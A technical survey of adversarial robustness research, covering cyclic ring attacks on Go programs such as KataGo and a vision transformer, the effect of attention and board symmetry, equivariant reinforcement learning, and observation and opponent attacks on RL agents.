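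A three-by-three filter passes information only between neighbouring points, so information needs many layers to travel between distant stones. An easy way to count a group's liberties is to pass a running total from stone to stone. If the total arriving from the east is three and the current stone has one liberty of its own, the layer passes four on to the west. This works for any group without a loop, because every total reaches the end of a branch.

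In a ring, a running total of liberties has no endpoint. Suppose a ring has twelve stones with one liberty each. After twelve steps, the total is 12 and the count has returned to its starting stone. Unless the network records where the count began, the count continues around the ring and adds the same liberties again. A ring that is close to capture can then appear to have plenty of liberties.

Wu's main evidence came from editing positions so that the surrounding stones no longer joined into a ring. The error then disappeared, even when the stones still enclosed the inner group. Wu also estimated that vulnerable large rings occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, so the simple rule is almost always right and training does little to replace it. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, are common, and the network needs only a few layers to handle them.

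Wu was more than 70% confident that convolution and scarce data together were the main reason for the weakness, but thought a transformer might or might not do better. Part of the argument applies to any architecture. Programmers often make the same mistake when they write code to explore a network of connections. They don't record which places the code has visited, because the code is simpler that way and fails only on loops. Attention lets distant points interact directly, but a transformer still has to work out which stones belong together and avoid counting liberties twice.

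### Replacing convolution with attention

Tseng and colleagues tested the role of convolution by building a Go program around a 16-layer vision transformer with patches of two by two points. They kept KataGo's input features, output layers and self-play method. They trained the transformer only on games between vision transformers, so it could not have picked up the error from a convolutional program's games.

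At 32,768 visits, the program's estimated rating was 3863, just below the highest rating any human had reached (3877). At 65,536 visits, it won two of three games against professionals, but at that setting it lost 78% of its games to a version of the cyclic attacker that Tseng and colleagues had fine-tuned against it. At 512 visits, it lost 2.5% of games to the original attacker, which had trained only against KataGo. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, beat it with a ring at 65,536 visits without computer help during the game.

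*Vision transformer*, a page on the project's website, describes one of the fine-tuned attacker's wins. The attacker began preparing its inner group in the centre at move 17, and the transformer completed a ring around it at move 248. The transformer captured the inner group at move 255, the usual remedy, but the attacker played back into the empty space and formed a new group there. By move 283 the transformer could no longer save the ring, and the attacker captured it at move 335.

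Breaking the ring corrected the transformer's evaluation, as it had in the convolutional programs. Tseng and colleagues constructed an 11-by-11 position with a ring in which Black was winning. At 512 visits, the transformer estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9%. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%. More search also helped on this small board. At 2,048 visits, the estimate for the original position was 6.5%.

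The 16-layer transformer makes errors even on small boards, which should be easier for a shallow network to analyse. This is evidence against the objection that 16 layers may be too few to analyse a whole board, although Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would solve the problem.

Tseng and colleagues also trained a ten-block convolutional program with similar self-play settings as a control. The attacker they had fine-tuned against the transformer beat this program too, so it was not exploiting a weakness specific to attention. Both programs became more vulnerable to the original attacker as they grew stronger, so average-case and worst-case performance moved in opposite directions. The convolutional program became vulnerable at a lower playing strength. Tseng and colleagues suggest that transformers may be marginally more robust at equal strength, but one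 training run of each is not enough to establish a small difference.

The transformer's loss to a professional also suggests that training data matter more than architecture. Ryan Li gained an early lead with the "Flying Dagger", a complicated sequence of opening moves in a corner. Early versions of KataGo also misplayed it, until its training included hand-picked positions from the sequence, which the transformer's training did not. The transformer, which learned by self-play, thus shared two separate weaknesses with convolutional programs.

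### What the attacks cost

A program is more robust in practice if training an attacker to beat it takes more compute. The table gives Tseng and colleagues' figures for each attacker's training compute in GPU-days, where one GPU-day is one V100 graphics processor running for a day. Each total includes the compute used to train any earlier attacker from which that attacker started.

| Target program | Attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's cost | Target's cost |
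| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo, 2022 | Original | 4,096 | 97% | 2,223 | 21,681 |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on some ring positions | Fine-tuned | 65,536 | 56% | 3,671 | 41,511 |
| KataGo after nine rounds of adversarial training | Fine-tuned | 65,536 | 42% | 7,337 | 28,296 |
| Vision transformer | Original | 512 | 2.5% | 2,223 | 563 |
| Vision transformer | Fine-tuned | 65,536 | 78% | 2,632 | 563 |

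The attacker used about 10% as much training compute as the 2022 KataGo, while the fine-tuned attacker used more than four times as much as the transformer. The higher ratio does not mean that the transformer was harder to attack, because the transformer's training was very short and most of the fine-tuned attacker's compute went into learning to beat KataGo.

The cost of adapting an existing attacker is a fairer comparison. This took 409 GPU-days for the transformer. For two versions of KataGo that had trained on ring positions, it took 293 and 1,098. The transformer's figure lies between these, so the costs give no clear sign that attention made the attack harder. (The figures of 409 and 563 GPU-days for the transformer runs are estimates for a more efficient setup. The actual runs took 711 and 1,247.)

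The two adversarially trained programs serve as a comparison. Since December 2022, KataGo's developer has started some of its self-play games from positions with rings, at first 0.08% and later a few tenths of a percent. For the other program, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the improved KataGo. The final version lost 42% of games at 65,536 visits to an attacker trained for longer than the earlier ones. A separately trained attacker won 81% of games against it at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so the defence gave some protection when the program searched more.

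These loss rates are lower than the transformer's 78%, but they don't isolate the effect of adversarial training, because KataGo is far stronger than the transformer when both use 65,536 visits.

Adversarial training worked much better against a fixed attacker than against a newly fine-tuned one. One attacker won 65% of games at 4,096 visits against the December 2023 KataGo. After KataGo trained on the attacker's positions, the same attacker won only 3% against the May 2024 version. Tseng and colleagues then fine-tuned another attacker against that version, and it won 75% at the same number of visits.

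### Mixing convolution and attention

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, report a much larger benefit from attention. Their network, ResTNet, alternates between convolutional and attention blocks. They trained a version with seven convolutional and three attention blocks, and a network with ten convolutional blocks, on the same million games between strong human players. Each network then played 720 games against the original cyclic attacker. The convolutional network lost 70.44% and ResTNet lost 23.91%.

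Ju and colleagues also had the networks predict who would own each point at the end of the game, from 1 for Black to −1 for White. The mean squared error on games with rings was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for ResTNet. Predicting 0 everywhere, which treats every point as undecided, would give an error of 1. ResTNet was therefore about as accurate on average as that baseline, while the convolutional network was confidently wrong.

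Attention also helped with ladders, in which one player chases a stone diagonally across the board. Ju and colleagues trained a small classifier on each network's internal representation to predict whether the stone would escape. Accuracy was 59.15% for the convolutional network and 80.01% for ResTNet. This supports the idea that attention helps a network combine information from distant parts of the board.

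The result differs from that of Tseng and colleagues partly because Ju and colleagues used an attacker trained against KataGo and did not adapt it to ResTNet. The vision transformer lost only 2.5% of its games against the same attacker, but 78% after the attacker was fine-tuned. A loss rate of 23.91% against a fixed attacker is therefore weak evidence that ResTNet would withstand one trained to beat it.

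Ju and colleagues also started every game from one of 24 positions that already contained a ring, taken from games between the attacker and KataGo. This setup tests whether a network can handle an existing ring, but not how easily an opponent can induce the network to build one, so the loss rates are not comparable with those from complete games. The published margins of error, about three points, are also too narrow because they treat all 720 games as independent, although each starting position was used for 30 of them.

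After ruling out convolution, Tseng and colleagues suggested that self-play was the likely cause, because a program that only plays itself may explore too few strategies. But Ju and colleagues' convolutional network misjudged rings after training on human games, without any self-play. A lack of examples of rings could explain both results, since Wu estimates that a notable ring appears in top professional play only once every few years.

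The experiments show that the weakness can occur without convolution, but that architecture can affect its severity. Tseng and colleagues found that attention alone does not prevent cyclic attacks, but they can't say precisely how much it helps because their transformer and KataGo differ greatly in training and strength. When Ju and colleagues controlled the training data and the number of blocks, adding attention reduced losses by about two thirds. Part of this reduction could come from better play in general, since ResTNet also won 60.9% of its games against four ordinary KataGo networks, while the convolutional network won 53.6%.

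Neither study compares the worst-case robustness of two otherwise similar networks. That would require fine-tuning the attacker separately against ResTNet and the ten-block convolutional network, with the same amount of computation, and then playing complete games. Testing a pure transformer trained on the same human games would show whether the benefit depends on mixing convolutional and transformer layers.

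### Board symmetry

A Go board can be rotated four ways, each with or without a reflection, which gives eight equivalent orientations. Ideal move probabilities are equivariant, meaning they rotate and reflect with the board, while an ideal win estimate is invariant, meaning it stays the same. Ordinary convolution doesn't guarantee either property, but a program can enforce both by averaging the network's outputs over all eight orientations, after turning each set of move probabilities back to the original orientation. Wang, Gleave and colleagues describe averaging move probabilities this way as KataGo's default behaviour, and one version of their attacker's search did the same to predict KataGo's moves more accurately.

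Averaging reduces errors that occur in only some orientations. Suppose a player's true chance of winning is 10%. If the network estimates 90% in one orientation and 10% in the other seven, the average is 20%, which is close to the truth. If it estimates 90% in all eight, the average is also 90%. Errors on rings are probably of the second kind, because a ring is still a ring when the board turns, and the network can count liberties twice in any orientation. A G-CNN would have the same limitation, since it repeats every error in every orientation.

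To resist cyclic attacks, a network has to generalise between rings of different sizes and shapes, but no rotation or reflection turns a small ring into a large one. During Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds of adversarial training, the attackers changed the size and position of the ring and the shape of the group inside it. A person could defend against all these variations in much the same way, but KataGo's defence against one often failed against the next.

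Chess has fewer symmetries because pawns move in only one direction and castling differs between the two sides of the board. Exchanging the colours and flipping the board still gives an equivalent position, as does mirroring the board left to right if neither player can castle. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) found that a chess engine sometimes gave opposing evaluations to equivalent positions. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that, for four kinds of transformation, every language model tested often gave evaluations of equivalent positions that differed by more than 300 centipawns, or three pawns.

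These tests can reveal an error even when nobody knows the correct evaluation, because two contradictory evaluations can't both be right. But consistent evaluations can still be wrong, so *TsuGO* (2026), a benchmark that gives language models rotated, reflected and recoloured Go problems, measures consistency separately from accuracy.

### Newer transformer networks

Transformers have since overtaken convolutional networks in both games. Leela Chess Zero has used them since 2022. In a 2024 statement quoted in Matovic's *Lc0 Blog Post*, the project said its best transformer was nearly 300 rating points stronger than its best convolutional network when choosing moves without search. KataGo released its first official transformers in July 2026 and added them to its main training run in August. One of them is now its strongest rated network. Tseng and colleagues had earlier found their transformer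 weaker than convolutional networks with the same computation per move.

These ratings measure average-case performance. KataGo's ratings come from games against other KataGo networks, none of which was trained specifically to beat the new transformers. Earlier versions had high ratings and were still vulnerable to cyclic attacks, so a high rating doesn't show that the transformers are safe from them.

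The new networks make a better experiment possible. KataGo's training run now includes strong transformers and convolutional networks, and its self-play had already included ring positions for years. Researchers could train one network of each kind on the same games from this run and match their playing strength by adjusting the number of visits. They could then fine-tune an attacker against each with equal computation. If the attacker needed much more training to beat the transformer, that would be direct evidence that attention improves worst-case robustness in Go.

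## Symmetry and attacks in reinforcement learning

Go programs such as KataGo learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) tries actions and learns from the resulting rewards. Researchers also train simulated robots this way, and some have built symmetries into the agents' networks. They have measured how much this speeds up learning, but no one appears to have published a study of whether it makes an agent harder to attack.

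### How a symmetry enters a decision problem

At each step, the agent takes an action a in state s, receives a reward R(s, a), and moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a). A policy π gives the action for each state. The return is the sum of all future rewards, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γᵗ for some γ slightly below 1. The best policy has the highest expected return.

In a standard test called CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. The state consists of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed. Mirroring the scene changes the sign of all four numbers and swaps the two actions. A transformation g is a symmetry of the problem if it leaves the rewards and the dynamics unchanged:

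R(gs, ga) = R(s, a) and T(gs′ | gs, ga) = T(s′ | s, a)

States and actions have to transform together. If only the state were mirrored, the agent would push the cart the wrong way.

Wang, Walters and Platt (2022), in *SO(2)-Equivariant Reinforcement Learning*, proved that an optimal policy shares the symmetries of its problem. Let Q(s, a) be the best expected return after taking action a in state s. It is the only solution of

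Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ over s′ of T(s′ | s, a) · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

Replacing every state and action with its mirror image changes neither R nor T, and the sum and the maximum still cover all states and actions. Q(gs, ga) therefore solves the same equation as Q(s, a), so the two are equal. If no actions tie for best, the best action in gs is the mirror image of the best action in s, that is, π(gs) = gπ(s). A policy with this property is called equivariant.

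In *MDP Homomorphic Networks* (van der Pol, Worrall and colleagues, 2020), the network gets this property by averaging each layer's weights over the group. For example, a single layer that scores the two CartPole actions might use four weights for "left" (w_L) and four for "right" (w_R). Averaging the layer with its mirrored version replaces these with (w_L − w_R)/2 and (w_R − w_L)/2. The two sets are now negatives of each other, so the layer learns four numbers instead of eight, and experience with a pole falling left also improves the response to one falling right.

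### Faster learning from random starts

Van der Pol and colleagues tested equivariant networks on CartPole, a small grid world where the agent chases prey, and the video game Pong. In all three, the equivariant networks learned faster than ordinary networks with a similar number of weights. They also beat control networks built in the same way from non-symmetric or random weight patterns, so the symmetry itself helped. On Breakout, another video game, the difference was much smaller. The Pong runs covered only the first 15 million frames, while training usually takes 50 to 200 million, so they measure early learning speed rather than final skill.

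Wang, Walters and Platt used a simulated robot arm with a depth image from above, centred on the gripper. When the image rotates, the horizontal movement must rotate with it, while the changes in height and grip stay the same. They approximated SO(2), the group of all rotations in the plane, with four or eight evenly spaced rotations. With one learning algorithm, the equivariant network learned faster and reached a higher return in all three tasks. With another, only the equivariant network learned to pick up objects and open a drawer. The equivariant network had 2.3 million weights, compared with 2.6 million for the ordinary convolutional network.

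These are average-case results, because the simulator placed the objects at random, not adversarially, and the published curves are averages over four training runs. Another experiment comes closer to a worst-case test. The researchers trained the agents with the objects in a single orientation and tested them with the objects in random orientations. Only the equivariant agent coped with the new orientations.

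If the symmetry is exact, an adversary who can only rotate the starting layout gains nothing, as with an invariant classifier. But Wang, Walters and Platt point out that the symmetry is not exact if the camera is at the side or the robot's arm is visible in the image.

### When the symmetry is wrong

Suppose a robot has to get past a wall that spans four columns, numbered from left to right, with its only gap in column 1. The robot starts in column 2 or 3 and observes only its own position, not the wall. From either column, it needs to move left.

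Mirroring swaps columns 2 and 3, columns 1 and 4, and the actions "left" and "right". A deterministic policy that is equivariant to mirroring has these options:

- If it moves left in column 2, it must move right in column 3. From there it reaches column 4, where it has to do the same as in column 1, which is to drive forward. In column 1 this takes it through the gap, and in column 4 it hits the wall.
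- If it moves right in column 2, it must move left in column 3, so it goes back and forth between the two forever.
- If it drives forward in column 2, it does so in column 3 as well and hits the wall from both.

A deterministic equivariant policy fails from at least one of the two starting columns. If 80% of runs start in column 2, the best such policy succeeds in 80% of them, but it never succeeds if an adversary chooses the starting column. A policy that sometimes moves at random would eventually find the gap, but it would lose time. An ordinary network can learn to move left in both columns.

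*A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) derives a general lower bound on the expected error caused by this kind of conflict. An invariant classifier gives one answer for a whole orbit, so it does best by choosing the answer that is right most often, and it is wrong on the rest of the orbit. Adding up these unavoidable errors over all orbits gives the bound. For the robot's first move, the bound is 20%, the share of runs that start in column 3. Because the bound is an average, it can be tiny when conflicts are rare, but an adversary who can choose the state needs only one orbit with a conflict.

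The paper calls equivariance "incorrect" when an input and its transformed version both occur but need answers that don't match, and "extrinsic" when the transformed version never occurs. If the robot's camera showed the wall, the mirrored image would have the gap on the right. That image never occurs, so an equivariant policy could move left from both columns.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues tested the bound on robot policies that learned by imitating demonstrations. The robot either stacked a triangle on a cube, which works equally well mirrored, or pushed a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right, which doesn't. If a share c of the runs are stacking, a mirror-equivariant policy can succeed in at most 0.5 + 0.5c of all runs, or 75% for an equal mix. The equivariant policy's measured success rates followed this limit closely, while an ordinary convolutional network did about equally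 well on every mix.

Extrinsic equivariance can also be harmful. When the two sides of the workspace had different shades of grey, the equivariant policy could in principle tell them apart, but it succeeded in only 71.5% of sorting runs, compared with 99.5% for the ordinary network.

### Relaxing the symmetry

In reinforcement learning, an agent computes each state's value from the values of the states that follow, so an error in one state, such as one near an obstacle, also affects the states that lead to it. *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) compares a real problem with a symmetric version of it, made by averaging its rewards and dynamics over the group. If the largest one-step error is δ, the values in the two problems can differ by up to δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, a one-step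 error of 0.1 could change a value by as much as 10.

They tested this in a grid world with obstacles that the agent did not observe, like the wall in the example. As they added obstacles, the strictly equivariant agent got worse much faster than the others. Earlier methods, such as those of Finzi and colleagues (2021) and Park and colleagues (2025), relax the symmetry in the same way everywhere and did only slightly better than an ordinary agent.

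Chang and colleagues relaxed the symmetry only where it fails. They trained two models to predict the next state, one equivariant and one unconstrained. Where the two disagree strongly, the symmetry is probably broken, so the agent switches to an unconstrained policy. This agent did well with any number of obstacles. It also stayed stable on a simulated robot arm, where the strictly and approximately equivariant agents became unstable or failed. On a swimming robot with nearly exact symmetry, however, the strictly equivariant agent achieved a higher final return. Chang and colleagues use "robust" to mean robust to broken symmetry, and they did not test their method against an adversary. An adversary might exploit the switch by changing an observation just enough to select the wrong policy.

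*Leveraging Partial Symmetry for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found a similar decline in teams of agents, where a perfectly symmetric network did worse as increasing noise broke the symmetry. *Structuring Value Representations via Geometric Coherence in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) instead uses a penalty during training to learn approximate symmetries that the designer has not specified. A penalty does not guarantee exact equivariance, so it provides no certificate against an adversary who can apply the symmetry transformation.

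It can also lead to an unintended solution. In *Permutation Robustness Is Not Enough*, Thakur and Singhal (2026) trained a transformer to control three agents that had to cover three landmarks. Listing the agents in a different order should only reorder their actions, but the network also received each agent's identity and place in the list.

| Penalty weight | Actions that changed under a random order | Steps on which all agents acted alike |
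| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 49.8% | 18.7% |
| 0.01 | 19.6% | 73.9% |
| 0.05 | 11.2% | 87.8% |

The penalty made the network less sensitive to order largely by making the agents act alike, which trivially satisfies the symmetry. With four agents and a weight of 0.01, all the agents always chose the same action. It is less clear how much harm this did, because that run had the highest return of the six four-agent runs, but each setting was run only once. Thakur and Singhal tested random and reversed orders, which also gives an average-case measure. Three agents have only six possible orders, so testing all six would have given the exact worst case. Attention without identity or position information would not have needed such a test, because it is exactly equivariant to reordering.

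### Attacks on what the agent observes

An observation attack changes the agent's input but not the true state s. The agent receives s + δ and takes the action π(s + δ), but the consequences depend on s. In 2017, Sandy Huang and colleagues showed that methods for fooling image classifiers also work on policies. According to *Improving Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), any such method can be used if the agent chooses from a fixed list of actions.

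Many wrong actions barely reduce the agent's total return, so an attack that causes them may do little damage. The strongest adversary plans ahead and chooses each δ to minimise that return. Zhang and colleagues formalised this problem in 2020, and several defences then trained policies to respond smoothly to small changes. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) recounts that the early defences were not robust enough against stronger attacks.

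*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) trains the adversary by reinforcement learning and separates two causes of failure. The network may be fragile, so that a tiny change in its input causes a large change in its output. The policy may also be unsuited to unreliable observations, even if the network is smooth. In the paper's grid-world example, the adversary can report a cell next to the agent's true one, and an agent that acts on this report can walk into danger without any error by its network. A different architecture could make the network less fragile, but the agent would still have to learn not to rely on exact observations.

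If the problem is exactly symmetric under quarter turns, and these turns also leave the limit on δ unchanged, an equivariant policy has the same return under the strongest attack in all four orientations of a starting state. As with an invariant classifier, an attack that works from one starting state also works, once rotated, from the rotated state. An ordinary policy could have the same average return under attack but do much worse in one orientation, which an adversary could choose. Equivariance removes that extra loss, but it doesn't limit how low the common return can be.

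The architectures with the best evidence of robustness to observation attacks have built-in smoothness rather than symmetry. In *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations*, Nie, Ji and colleagues (2023) limited the Lipschitz constant of the whole policy network under the max norm, which gives the same kind of certificate as for an image classifier. If the constant is 1 and the attack changes each input value by at most ε, the chosen action can't change when its score leads the next best by more than 2ε. If this holds at every step of a run, the attack has no effect on the return. Nie and colleagues report better robustness than earlier methods at several attack strengths. In *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (2024), small Lipschitz bounds also made policies significantly more robust to random noise and targeted attacks,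 but performance fell somewhat.

Training can change which attacks work on a policy, as it does for image classifiers. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023) found that adversarially trained agents were more vulnerable than ordinary ones to several other kinds of change in their observations.

### Attacks by an opponent

In a game with two agents, an adversary can attack the other agent through the way it plays. Gleave and colleagues introduced this attack in *Adversarial Policies* (2019), using simulated robots that compete with each other. They kept the victim's policy fixed and trained an opponent against it by reinforcement learning. The opponent could affect the victim's inputs only by moving its own body. It learned to beat the victim reliably in less than 3% of the victim's training time, although its movements looked almost random.

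Humanoid victims were much more vulnerable than four-legged "Ant" victims. Gleave and colleagues link this to the larger number of values a humanoid observes, but the two robots also have different bodies and tasks, so this result does not compare architectures.

Training the victim against the adversary made it robust to that opponent. But according to *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022), a repeat of the attack on the retrained victim succeeded, and the retrained victim also did worse against normal opponents. The Go experiments used a similar attack, and Tseng and colleagues found that it still worked after they replaced convolution with attention.

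The training target can affect worst-case robustness even when every model compared is a transformer. A decision transformer learns from recorded games to choose actions that lead to a requested return. A risky move may have a high return in the records only because the opponent responded badly. *Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer* (Tang, Marques and Kamalaruban, 2024) replaced the recorded returns with estimates of the return against the opponent's best response. This raised worst-case returns against strong adversaries compared with other decision transformers.

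### Comparisons between architectures

Several studies compare convolutional networks and vision transformers in reinforcement learning without an adversary. Tao, Reda and van de Panne (2022), in *Evaluating Vision Transformer Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels*, found that convolutional networks generally did better. In *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation* (2021), agents learned to make a simulated figure walk and were then tested in a scene with different colours. With the same training method and a similar number of weights, the convolutional agent scored 569 and the transformer 94. The order could be different under attack.

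The closest comparison that includes an adversary comes from supervised learning. In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) trained networks to recognise three hand gestures that control a robot. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 (24 million weights) and a ViT-S (22 million) with the same procedure. The table gives accuracy under an iterative gradient attack that changes each pixel by up to eight brightness levels, and accuracy on newly collected images without an attack. AWP is a version of adversarial training that also perturbs the network's weights.

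| Limit in adversarial training | ResNet-50, attacked | ViT-S, attacked | ResNet-50, new images | ViT-S, new images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.3% | 0.8% | 93.5% | 94.1% |
| 1 | 18.9% | 21.3% | 86.1% | 84.6% |
| 2 | 55.3% | 48.0% | 76.0% | 83.3% |
| 4 | 77.0% | 72.3% | 68.6% | 75.2% |
| 8 | 60.7% | 43.9% | 51.8% | 41.1% |
| 4, with AWP | 75.0% | 58.3% | 67.7% | 85.5% |
| 8, with AWP | 47.6% | 61.4% | 41.4% | 66.6% |

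Some of these networks had probably stopped distinguishing the gestures. Always predicting "idle", the most common class, would score about 45% under attack and 41% on the new images. ViT-S at a limit of 8 and the ResNet at 8 with AWP both score close to this.

In the remaining rows, the ranking depends on what the comparison holds fixed. When both were trained at the same limit (2 or 4), the ResNet was more robust and the ViT was more accurate on new images. But the ResNet trained at 2 and the ViT trained at 4 were about equally accurate (76.0% and 75.2%), and the ViT was much more robust (72.3% against 55.3%). Lechner and colleagues conclude that transformers have an advantage. Their most robust network was a ViT with 304 million weights, which kept 89.7% under attack, but their largest ResNet had only 58 million. They also used a fairly weak attack, and classifying single gestures doesn't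 test how errors build up over a sequence of actions.

Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, attacked policies over whole sequences. They trained simulated robot arms with five imitation-learning methods and added the same small perturbation to every camera image. This reduced average task success by at least 65%. A transformer policy and two methods that generate actions indirectly, one of them a diffusion policy, were somewhat more resilient than the others. However, the five methods differ in training loss and in how they produce actions, as well as in architecture. Each attack was also designed to increase the loss of the method it targeted, which may predict failure better for some methods than for others. In *Test-time Adversarial Takeover* (2026), a patch held in front of the camera lets an attacker steer a robot controlled by a diffusion policy,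 so being more resilient to one attack does not make such policies safe from others.

No comparable figures seem to exist for equivariant policies. Wang, Walters and Platt's block-pulling task would be a good place to start because some non-equivariant agents also learned it, and an adversary can't reduce the return of an agent that never earned any. Researchers could train an equivariant and a non-equivariant policy until they earn the same return, then train a separate observation adversary against each with equal computation. Measuring the return at each of the eight orientations would show whether the equivariant policy loses less overall under attack or only loses the same amount at every orientation.
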